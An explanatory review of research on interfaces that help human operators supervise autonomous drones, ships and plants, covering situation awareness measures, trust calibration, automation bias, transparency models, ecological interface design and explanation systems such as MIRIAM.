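# Interfaces that let operators ask an autonomous physical system what is happening, what is not, and why it reports what it does

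## The three questions an operator asks

A cyber-physical system is software that senses and acts on physical equipment, such as a drone, a ship or a chemical plant. Many of these systems now run for hours without a human command, but a person, called the operator, usually supervises them and can step in. The operator may work in a control room, inside the vehicle or in a remote centre, and knows the system mainly through its interface, which consists of the maps, video, readings and messages on a screen. Research on these interfaces comes mostly from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and more recently from explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to make software give reasons for its outputs.

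A remote operator might supervise four drones searching for a missing walker. Each drone flies its own strip of a wooded valley, and onboard software checks the camera images for people. Twenty minutes into the search, Drones 1 and 3 are moving steadily across the map. Drone 2 has stopped over a clearing and reports that it has found a person. Drone 4 should have reported the end of its strip three minutes ago but has not. The operator has one ground team to send and needs to answer three questions first: What is each drone doing? Why has Drone 4 not reported? Why does Drone 2 report a person?

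Researchers have built interfaces close to this one. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested a display for four search drones. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built a detailed simulation in which one person runs a search-and-rescue fleet. The simulation shows how a message like Drone 2's comes about. A neural network scores each suspicious shape in the camera image, and the operator sets two thresholds for the score. Above the higher threshold, the drone stops, sends an alert and waits. Between the two, it scans further around the object and sends an alert that expires; if the score doesn't rise, the drone flies on. An alert is any message from a system that calls the operator's attention to something, and an alarm is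 an alert that demands a response. Barr and colleagues require a person to approve each find because such detectors mistake tree limbs and rocks for people and miss real victims.

Drone 4's missing report is an absent event, meaning something that was due, or would matter, but has not happened or has not reached the operator. The drone may be late, or it may have crashed or lost its radio link, and the screen can look the same in every case. An absent event can be harder to notice when no report was due, as when Drone 1 flies over the walker and its detector misses him.

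Knowing what the drones are doing requires situation awareness, which involves more than seeing them on a map. Most researchers follow the engineer Mica Endsley's three-level definition, which *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) sets out for pilots and controllers. At the level of perception, the operator sees that Drone 3 has 35% of its battery left. At comprehension, she understands that this is too little to finish the strip and fly home. At projection, she anticipates that the drone will turn back in six minutes and leave a gap in the search. A row of battery percentages supports perception well, but she must do the comprehension and projection herself for four aircraft. When a drone goes silent, the order reverses and perception depends on projection. Nothing about Drone 4 draws her attention, so she will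 notice the missing report only if she had already projected that one was due.

Whether an operator believes Drone 2's report depends on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as what guides people when a system is too complex to understand fully. They distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation when it is not trustworthy, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that works. Calibrated trust avoids both. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, describes it as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and actual performance. An operator needs that match to hold for the specific report being judged. A detector that is right 95% of the time across the whole valley may do much worse over a boulder field at dusk. An operator who gives every report 95% confidence would then be well calibrated on average but overconfident in the reports from the boulder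 field.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports despite available evidence against it. In one of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's test videos, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of seven people with drone experience believed that a person was there, even though the drone's video was on the screen. The result is only suggestive, because inexperienced viewers of the same video made ten comments that objects were hard to make out, so some people may have accepted the drone's report because the picture was poor. The bias can also occur when the system is silent. An operator who assumes that a fault would have triggered an alert may not look at Drone 4 at all. Researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance" for not acting when there is no alert.

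### Why supervision is hard

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about process plants and flight decks. Her starting point is that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. An irony, in her sense, is a solution that produces the opposite of what its designers expected. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, still use the word this way and apply it to their own field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

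Taking over control requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced plant operator changes a setting smoothly in a few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After long enough as a monitor, the expert may perform like the novice. Takeovers also usually come when something has already gone wrong and the equipment needs unusual handling, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average.

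An operator's knowledge of the current state also fades, or never forms. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take control of Drone 4 within seconds doesn't have that time, so she has to act on whatever the screen shows.

Watching is no easier: in vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system stops working. Having operators write down readings does not solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it. If one of Drone 3's motors weakens, the autopilot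 drives the others harder and the flight path stays straight until they have no power left to compensate.

Engineers install an automatic system because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this task impossible, at least in real time and in detail; the operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If the operator must follow the details, the computer has to work at a speed and with methods she can follow, even where another method would be more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who doubts a decision cannot trace it back to the point where she stops agreeing.

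Human-factors researchers call the combined effect the out-of-the-loop performance problem. People who supervise automation detect its failures later and handle them worse than people who were in control all along. Making the automation more reliable doesn't solve this, because operators get little practice with failures that rarely happen. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

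A drone operator can have too much to do, unlike Bainbridge's monitor, who has too little. Studies of fleets use a measure called fan-out, which *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality table for drone control, describes as an estimate of how many drones one person can handle. It compares activity time, during which a drone works usefully by itself, with interaction time, which the operator must spend on it. If a drone works for three minutes per cycle and needs thirty seconds of attention, the estimate is about six drones. The real limit can be lower. Barr and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators with extensive control tasks worked well with two drones, while even experienced ones had trouble with three in complex settings. Fan-out is also an average, so it doesn't show whether several drones will need attention at once. An operator can manage six drones if they need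 attention in turn, but not if Drone 2 finds a person in the same minute that Drone 4 stops reporting. One participant in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study found it "very stressful and difficult to watch all four drones at once".

### How researchers measure whether an interface helps

The most direct way to test situation awareness is to stop the task and ask. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions, such as which drone has the lowest battery or which has gone longest without a report. The experimenter scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found more evidence for SAGAT than for any other measure. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected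 a difference that theory predicted, for instance between two displays, 85.5% of the time, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that applied the method as designed. Both percentages assume that the predicted difference existed.

SAGAT requires freezing the task, which is impossible in a real search, and its questions may test memory as much as awareness. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze. The experimenter asks questions one at a time while the task runs and the screens stay visible, and records the accuracy and response time of each answer. An operator who knows where to look answers quickly. But the operator may postpone a question until she has time for it, and the scores tend to vary with workload. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM detected predicted differences in only 64% of cases, and that in six of 15 studies the questions themselves harmed performance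 or added to workload. Nguyen and colleagues also object that a question can direct attention to its own answer. This is a serious problem for anyone studying silence, because asking during the search when Drone 4 last reported alerts the operator that Drone 4 is worth checking.

Self-ratings are cheaper. After the task, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks the operator for ten ratings in three groups, covering the demands on her attention (D), the attention she had to supply (S) and her understanding of the situation (U). *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula:

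SART = U − (D − S)

An operator's SART score rises by four points if her ratings for alertness and spare capacity rise by four points in total, even if she understood nothing more. Moens and colleagues found that most studies show no significant correlation between SART and the question-based measures, and they cite an argument that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload instead. The weakness is clearest when an expected event doesn't happen, because an operator who never noticed that Drone 4 had stopped reporting has no reason to lower her rating.

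Researchers commonly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang used an unweighted version without the physical item. Median workload was 66 when one drone wrongly reported a person, and 86 and 84.5 in two videos where two drones gave explanations at once and one of them was wrong. A better display that raises workload may make other parts of the operator's job harder, so researchers often collect this rating alongside an awareness score.

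Better awareness does not guarantee better decisions. Bakdash (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of situation awareness and task performance, so awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results plausibly ranged from slightly negative to 0.60. Endsley's 2019 review of the literature had found a stronger link, but Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues objected in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) that the review selected statistically significant results, which inflates the average. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate association. Some critics reject the concept of situation awareness because they think it groups several different mental processes under one label.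 Designers whose display raises SAGAT scores still have to show that operators act better with it.

An operator deciding whether to believe an alert acts better by relying on the system appropriately. One common definition of appropriate reliance, given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is agreeing with the system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong report is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that asking people how much they trust a system does not show how often they make either error, since a person can trust a system highly and still accept every wrong report. Their search of the literature since 2018 found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and 20 of those used novices.

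### A worked example

Operators can get better at accepting right reports while they get worse at rejecting wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure then hides the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the drones' reports are right. Without explanations, operators accept 80% of right reports and 40% of wrong ones. The designers add a short explanation to each report, and acceptance rises to 90% of right reports and 60% of wrong ones. Over 1,000 reports, 950 of them right and 50 wrong, the results are these:

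| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted | 760 | 855 |
| Right reports rejected | 190 | 95 |
| Wrong reports rejected | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong reports accepted | 20 | 30 |
| Correct judgements | 790 (79%) | 875 (87.5%) |

Correct judgements rise from 79% to 87.5%. The share of wrong reports that operators catch falls from 60% to 40%. In general, if p is the share of reports that are right, a the share of right reports accepted and r the share of wrong reports rejected, then:

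accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

With p at 0.95, accuracy depends mostly on the first term. The explanations in this example raise accuracy whenever more than two thirds of reports are right, even though they make operators worse at catching errors. An operator who accepted every report without looking would score 95%, better than either group, and would catch no errors. The approval step exists because the detector makes mistakes, so an explanation can raise average accuracy while doing harm in the very cases the operator is there to catch.

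For every 1,000 reports, the explanations prevent 95 wrong rejections but add ten wrong acceptances. They are worthwhile unless a wrong acceptance is more than nine and a half times as harmful as a wrong rejection. That is hard to imagine in a search, where rejecting a correct report may leave the walker in the valley and accepting a wrong one wastes a trip by the ground team. It is easy to imagine when a wrong report tells an operator to shut down a healthy engine in flight.

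In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model designed to be right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. The first group decided correctly 61.8% of the time and the second 66.9%, though either would have reached 75% by accepting every overall verdict. The second group followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Rates of overriding wrong advice did not differ detectably across the study's four groups, so the experiment gives no sign that fuller advice helped people catch errors, but it does not establish that the added verdicts and explanations made them worse at it. Judging car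 prices at home is also very different from operating a system during a mission. However, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar pattern on three other datasets, where explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

An interface that helped people tell right reports from wrong ones would lead them to follow right advice more often and also override wrong advice more often. In the car experiment, each percentage point gained in following right advice came with a loss of 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice. The loss would have been one point if people had simply agreed with the model more often, without examining the cars more closely.

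## Theories of what an interface should show

Operators need something to check a report against to tell whether it is right, and researchers disagree about what the screen should show them. Some would show the software's reasoning. Others would show the physical process that the software controls, answer only the questions the operator asks, or hide the automation if it is reliable enough. Research on alarms also finds that believing an alert and believing that silence means nothing is wrong are different habits, and a display can support one without supporting the other.

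### Showing the software's plans and reasons

Human-factors researchers use "transparency" to mean making a system's goals, state, reasons and limits visible to its operator. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists other uses of the word, such as openness about organisations, data and algorithms. Much of the research on transparency for operators follows the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They use "agent" to mean software that makes its own plans. Their model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what an operator knows about the world, to describe what an interface discloses about the agent.

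Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. For Drone 3, this would be its position, battery charge and planned route. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype that draws a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan.

Level 2 adds the agent's reasons, mostly the constraints that shaped the plan. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell, each vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the planner passed over the nearest vehicle.

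Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are. For example, a wide margin around a projected flight path can show that the drone may not follow the path closely.

Operators don't always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an urgent case, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough, without the reasoning.

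Chen and colleagues mainly predict that a more transparent interface will calibrate operators' trust in the system rather than simply raise it. If the screen shows that Drone 3 planned its route from an old weather report, the operator should trust the route less. Calibrated trust should help her accept good plans and override bad ones, so both a and r should rise in the previous section's worked example. They also consider a failure that the example left out, in which an operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. Transparency should make this rarer too, since an operator who knows the constraints is less likely to break them. They expect workload to rise with the amount of information, although software can offset part of the increase by calculating projections that the operator would otherwise have to work out.

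How an interface presents a prediction can change the operator's decision. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, it looks fivefold. People also take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, so Chen and colleagues advise military designers to show the chance of mission success instead of the chance of failure. A display that follows this advice also steers the operator, who may decide differently about whether to approve the same flight if it is described as "90% likely to return" rather than "10% likely to crash".

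Chen and colleagues describe a display for lost radio links that would help with Drone 4. A red X marks where and when contact ended. One dashed line runs on to the original destination, and another shows where the aircraft was programmed to go if it lost contact. A circle marks where it will head once the link returns. The operator can see what to expect instead of looking at a frozen icon. However, these marks appear only if the system registers the lost link. They won't appear if Drone 4's radio still works but its software has failed to send the report.

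Chen and colleagues present this display as an example of level 2, the agent's reasons. But it shows where the drone was last seen, which is current state, and where it will go, which is a prediction. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the nuclear industry, argues that the model has weak conceptual foundations and that its content and structure are ambiguous, as this overlap illustrates. Researchers who build displays from the model put the same information at different levels, sometimes within one design, and even designs from the laboratory that created it are inconsistent with each other. If two "level 2" displays contain different information, a good result with one is weak evidence that the other works. The report also reviews tests of the model and finds their results inconsistent.

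*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) keeps three levels but starts from the operator's needs instead of the agent's attributes. The levels cover what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in a similar case. Sanneman and Shah move the agent's goals from level 1 to level 2 because goals explain actions. They also warn that irrelevant information can confuse people and add to their workload. A designer who works through the SAT levels for all four drones might display the reasons for Drone 1's altitude, while one who starts from the decision about the ground team would leave them out.

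### Showing the physical process

The SAT model depends on the agent having a correct picture of its own situation. Ecological interface design, an older approach from the control of industrial plants, shows operators the plant itself. The engineers who originated it, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, were concerned with faults that nobody had foreseen. In *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), they distinguish events that operators meet often, rare events for which designers have prepared procedures, and events that neither group anticipated. They hold that unanticipated events cause most life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. Control room designers usually list possible faults and work out what an operator would need to diagnose each one, which leaves out any fault not on the list.

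Their alternative starts from the constraints a plant obeys when nothing is wrong. These constraints come from physical laws, from the way engineers connected the plant's parts and from the purposes it serves. A fault breaks at least one of them. To notice the break, an operator needs to see every variable in the broken constraint. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the interface has to represent all the ones that matter to the plant's goals.

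A water tank shows how this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 litres flow into the tank each second and 6 flow out. Because water does not vanish, the volume V must change at a rate equal to the difference:

dV/dt = inflow − outflow

The tank should gain 120 litres a minute, but the level gauge shows a gain of only 30. Either 90 litres a minute are leaking out, or one of the instruments is wrong.

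No single reading looks unusual, since both flows are normal, the tank is filling and no level has crossed an alarm limit. To find the discrepancy from three separate gauges, the operator would have to note the level twice, time the interval and do the subtraction, and she would have no particular reason to start. A display could instead mark the level calculated from the flows beside the measured level. After ten minutes the two marks would be 900 litres apart.

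Without a second source, the operator knows from the gap only that something is wrong, not which explanation is correct. If the pump speed and valve setting also imply an inflow of 8 litres a second, the inflow meter is probably accurate and a leak becomes more likely. The approach therefore depends heavily on good instruments. Reising's (1999) thesis, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, examines this dependence.

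Vicente and Rasmussen analysed a larger system in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (1990). Two simulated reservoirs have to supply water at 40 °C and 20 °C, and the operator controls six valves, two pumps and two heaters. They describe this plant at several levels, from its purposes down through the balances of mass and energy and the functions of heating and storage to the valves and pumps. A leak in a reservoir disturbs the stored water, then the mass and energy balances, and in the end the supply. An operator can trace the problem down from the threatened purpose to the failed part. The levels also show side effects that an ordinary diagram of pipes and valves does not. For example, cold water that refills a reservoir also cools it, so correcting the volume can spoil the temperature.

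How an interface displays information matters as much as what it displays. Vicente and Rasmussen criticise control rooms that give each sensor its own dial. They imagine a person tying shoelaces by typing commands to two robot arms while watching 15 meters for the positions of the laces, the arms and the shoe. The meters would supply all the data, but a broken lace would be hard to spot. In their later paper, Vicente and Rasmussen support graphical displays with an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had people judge sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Those who judged by eye were rarely exact but always close. More of those who calculated got the precise answer, but their answers varied more than ten times as much because a few were very wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that experienced operators who use the same display daily are in a good position to benefit from perception,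 but they don't claim that perception is always better than analysis.

In the drone search, this approach would help the operator notice Drone 3's weakening motor, which the autopilot hides. The drone now uses more power than its speed, load and the wind require. A display that compares the power used with the power required would show the fault while there is still time to bring the drone home. The approach could also help with Drone 4 if the operator can see that, given its speed and distance, the drone should have finished.

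No physical law links a camera image to the presence of a person, though. When Drone 1 flies over the walker and its detector misses him, the drone's energy and motion remain consistent, so an ecological display shows nothing wrong. It also does little to explain Drone 2's report, because the reason for that report lies in a neural network's score. The display is further limited by the designer's analysis, since an operator cannot see a property the designer left out. "You have to trust the designer", Vicente and Rasmussen write. They answer that conservation laws still hold after a fault and so give the operator a basis for control even in a situation nobody planned for.

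### Letting reliable automation go unnoticed

Both approaches put more on the screen. Human-factors researchers use "transparency" to mean that the operator can see into the system. Engineers in remote manipulation and computer networking have long used "transparent" to mean nearly the opposite, a technology so well made that its user forgets it is there. Skraaning and colleagues call the first meaning seeing-into and the second seeing-through. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted a little of each, with the computer going unnoticed so that the operator can see into the plant.

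Electronic stability control in cars is the clearest success for seeing-through design. When a car begins to lose its grip, the system brakes individual wheels to correct the skid while the driver keeps steering. Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives worldwide each year, and they see little technical reason to explain its workings to drivers. An explanation would hardly help, because the correction doesn't need the driver's approval and is over before the driver could read about it. Drivers still need to know when the system fails, so cars that have it normally include a dashboard warning lamp.

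Advocates of seeing-through design predict that operators will perform better because they can focus on the tasks that need attention. Skraaning and colleagues expect the alternative, a radical attempt to show everything about advanced automation, to almost certainly overload operators. They also reject the assumption that more disclosure is the natural remedy for poor trust. Trust has many sources besides information about how a system works, and designers may want transparency for other reasons.

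A designer may wrongly judge a function too reliable to need an operator, as Boeing did with a flight-control function on the 737 MAX that contributed to two fatal crashes. Seeing-through design can reassure an operator wondering about Drone 4 only if the drone's failures reliably produce an alert. Otherwise, her screen looks the same whether the drone is working or has failed.

Skraaning and colleagues add a middle course between hiding the automation's workings and showing them. In this approach, which they call translucent, the operator gets a simplified rationale for what the automation does, without a full account of how it works. This may be the most that anyone can offer for a deep neural network. However, they found no worked-out design method for it and no guidance on when to choose one approach over another.

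### Answering the question the operator has

What a simplified rationale should leave out depends on the question. The computer scientist Tim Miller, drawing on philosophy and psychology, argues that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question. People also expect a few selected causes rather than the whole chain of events, and they follow up if the answer misses their point, as they would in conversation.

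"Why does Drone 2 report a person?" can mean several things. The operator may want to know why the software took the shape for a person rather than a rock, and the useful answer is about its outline or heat. She may want to know why Drone 2 reported it when Drone 1 had flown over the same clearing, and the answer may be the camera angle. Or she may want to know why the drone stopped instead of scanning further, and the answer is that the score passed the higher of her two thresholds. All three answers can be true, but only one answers the question she meant to ask. Sanneman and Shah include a related question at their third level, which is what it would take to get a different outcome.

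On this view, a fixed list of reasons beside every alert will often fail to answer the operator's question, and she must read it anyway. If she can ask, she gets a relevant answer, but asking takes time and she must first notice that something needs explaining. She can easily notice this for Drone 2, which has sent an alert, but she will not ask about Drone 4 if she has not noticed that its report is missing.

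Porathe (2021), in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, proposes giving the operator an explanation before she asks for one. In his example, she watches several ships remotely and has not looked at one of them for some time. When the software on that ship needs help, an alarm sounds and a window opens. It shows the situation, the software's interpretation of it and the action it plans, with a timer counting down until the ship acts by itself. In a related sketch, a boat approaches from the right and has priority. A solid green line shows the planned turn behind the boat, dashed green lines show other lawful manoeuvres, and yellow and red lines show manoeuvres that would break the rules. The operator can click on a line to override the plan. She can also see why the ship would turn right and not left, without having to ask that contrastive question.

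To do this, the software has to infer correctly what she needs. Porathe recognises that it may miss a problem, in which case the window never opens, or misdiagnose it, in which case the window shows irrelevant information and wastes her time when she has least to spare. He had not yet tried the idea with operators, so it is unknown how often either failure would occur.

Explanations compete with the emergency for the operator's attention, whether she requests them or the system sends them unprompted. Some researchers therefore argue that much of the explaining belongs before or after the time-critical moment. Before launch, the operator and the planning software could agree that Drone 4 will finish its strip 17 minutes into the search and then report, and that it will fly home if it loses its link. At minute 12 she then knows what it is doing, why, and what comes next, without receiving any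 message. If it has not reported by minute 20, she knows that something has not gone to plan. During the mission the drones need to report only departures from the plan, and these messages can be short because she already knows the background. A debriefing afterwards can correct her understanding of how the software decides before the next search.

This approach can mislead operators when events make the plan wrong. If a headwind delays Drone 4 by five minutes, an operator who doesn't know about the wind will treat a normal delay as a fault. Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's decision software ashore, fed with the same data, so that when the link drops, the operator can watch a simulation of what the ship is probably doing. He accepts that the simulation would soon go out of date. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an article from the Joint Air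 Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited institute, argues that no amount of training can make up for displays that obscure what the automation is doing.

### Believing alerts and believing silence

The theories so far mostly treat trust in a system as one thing, but Joachim Meyer divides it into compliance with alerts and reliance on silence. Chen and colleagues take this distinction from him, and Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens applied it to drone control. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because operators learn that alerts are often wrong. Missed events should mainly reduce reliance, because operators learn that the system can stay silent when something is wrong, so they go back to checking the raw video.

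A designer usually has to trade one against the other. Suppose that a drone's camera takes 1,010 images, ten of which contain a person, and that the designer can set a low or a high threshold for an alert. With invented but plausible error rates, the results might be these:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People detected, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| False alerts, out of 1,000 images with no person | 50 | 5 |
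| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 55% |
| Share of people missed | 10% | 40% |

Raising the threshold makes each alert much more believable but makes silence less reliable as a sign that no one is there. An operator who has a single level of trust in "the detector" will misjudge one or the other. If she initially puts the chance that the walker is in the valley at 80%, a full sweep without a confirmed find should lower her estimate to 29% at the low threshold. At the high threshold, it should lower her estimate only to 62%, and she should probably send the drones over again.

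The two forms of trust therefore need separate support. An explanation attached to Drone 2's alert may improve compliance, since it gives the operator something to check. It cannot help with images that produced no alert, for which she needs other information, such as which ground the cameras covered, in what light, and how often the detector misses people in such conditions. In practice, the two forms of trust may not be completely separate. An operator who has dismissed 50 false alerts in a row may also start to doubt the detector when it gives no alert, even though a detector that alerts so readily misses very little.

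The SAT model does little to address this point. Chen and colleagues classify an operator's decisions by whether the automation was right and whether the operator accepted its suggestion, so every case in their scheme begins with a suggestion. They also propose redefining reliance as how far an operator depends on the agent instead of consulting other sources. That definition may be useful for studying how people accept plans, but it omits the part of Meyer's idea that concerns silence.

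### Where the predictions differ

The theories lead to different predictions about adding the software's reasons to every alert on the drone display. Suppose Drone 2's report arrives while two other drones also need attention. The SAT model predicts that the operator will judge the report better but have somewhat more work to do. An advocate of seeing-through design would expect the extra reading to harm her handling of the other drones. An advocate of explanation as dialogue would expect the reasons to add less work if she could open them on request, but she might then never look at them. A test that scores only her judgement of Drone 2's report cannot distinguish between these predictions, because the predicted harm is to her handling of the other drones.

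The theories also differ in how they handle software that has a wrong estimate of its own state. If Drone 3 carries more weight than its software assumes, a SAT display can show a clear goal, sensible reasons and a high-confidence forecast, all derived from the same error. Porathe's window would stay closed. An ecological display would show the drone using more power than its assumed load requires, provided the power reading does not come from the faulty estimate. Vicente and Rasmussen's approach should therefore do best on unforeseen physical faults, and the SAT model should do better when the operator asks about the software's plan.

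The research on compliance and reliance suggests that clear explanations could improve operators' decisions about alerts without helping them notice events the detector misses. Explanations could even make operators worse at noticing these events, if a persuasive account of each alert convinces them that the detector misses nothing. This harm would not show up in an experiment where every trial begins with an alert.

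Researchers disagree about how much of this needs testing. Vicente and Rasmussen hold that designers can and should decide what an interface shows by analysis, and use experiments to find the best way to draw it. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that no known analytical method can replace realistic tests of a transparency design. Vicente and Rasmussen are right that analysis can establish which variables an operator needs to detect a leak. But they also concede, in their 1992 paper, that making information available does not guarantee that anyone will notice it or interpret it correctly, and Vicente had already tested the approach experimentally in his 1991 doctoral thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*. Whether an extra line of text helps or distracts an operator depends on how much attention she has left at that moment, which none of the theories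 quantifies.

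## How systems compute answers to "why" and "why not"

An interface can show a reason only if software has worked one out. Prototype builders have taken reasons from an expert's commentary, the costs a planner compares, a probability model of a plant, and the rules a system follows. The source they choose determines which questions an operator can ask and which of the system's mistakes an answer can reveal.

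### Reasons supplied by an expert

MIRIAM is a chat interface for autonomous underwater vehicles. Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh developed it with SeeByte, a company that makes control software for such vehicles. Operators on shore have trouble keeping track of what the vehicles are doing, partly because messages sent through water as sound carry little data and often fail to arrive. SeeByte's software may also change a vehicle's tasks when the current shifts or a sensor finds something new.

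MIRIAM runs beside SeeByte's map display. It copies mission and vehicle data into a database as they arrive (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018, *Keep Me in the Loop*). When an operator types a question about a vehicle's battery, hand-written rules turn the sentence into a database query, and a template turns the result into a reply. The rules can also use the previous question to interpret a follow-up such as "What about vehicle1?"

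The database contains the battery level but not the reason a vehicle has started to climb. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, obtained reasons by a "speak-aloud" method, in which an expert watched videos of missions and explained what the vehicles were doing and why. The researchers arranged these explanations in a tree. At the top is an event an operator might see, such as a vehicle spiralling upwards. The branches below give possible reasons. The vehicle may be surfacing to fix its position by GPS, or moving to the depth at which it travels between tasks. Lower branches add detail, for example that a GPS fix at the start of a survey improves the survey data.

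When the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission's status and history to work out which reasons are possible. It labels its confidence in each reason as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low. In one example, both reasons for the climb start at medium confidence. When the operator asks again after the vehicle reaches its survey area, MIRIAM gives the GPS fix as the reason, with high confidence. MIRIAM uses the same tree to answer "why not" questions. If the operator asks why a vehicle is not visiting a target, MIRIAM looks for the constraint or procedure preventing the visit.

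The method needs no access to the control software's internals, so Chiyah Garcia and colleagues argue that it would work equally well for hand-written rules or a neural network. But the answers depend on the expert's understanding. If the expert misread why vehicles climb, MIRIAM would repeat the error on every mission, possibly with high confidence. *Explainable Autonomy through Natural Language* (Chiyah Garcia, 2019) adds that the work is manual, that it may not scale to larger systems, and that experts may find it hard to explain systems that learned their behaviour. This last drawback weakens the claim that the method suits any kind of software, because an expert's comments on a video of a vehicle are useful only if the expert can tell why the vehicle acted.

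### MIRIAM's trials

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested how much an answer should contain. Their 21 participants all worked on software for underwater vehicles, some of them as operators. Each watched three videos of missions in which someone questioned MIRIAM. One group of seven saw answers that listed several reasons in detail, another saw a single detailed reason, and the last saw several reasons in a few words each. The average ratings were these:

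| | Several reasons, detailed | One reason, detailed | Several reasons, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust | 77% | 68% | 72% |

Brief answers with several reasons scored significantly higher than the others on both ratings of understanding, but the differences in trust were not significant. In an earlier study of song recommendations, Todd Kulesza and colleagues had favoured answers that were both complete and detailed. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the specialists in their own study already knew the details and found them distracting.

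Listing several reasons helped most clearly in the second video, where the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second. People who had been shown only one reason saw MIRIAM appear to switch explanations, while the others had already seen the later reason on the list. An operator who knows that two explanations are still possible is also less likely to act too early on the wrong one.

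The trial is weaker evidence that explanations help at all, since every group received them. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether it was correct. The statistical test also appears to have counted each person's ratings of the three videos separately, which makes 21 people look like a larger sample. By the last video, the group that saw one detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work, so the advantage of brief lists may not last. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) later described the improvement in operators' understanding as marginal.

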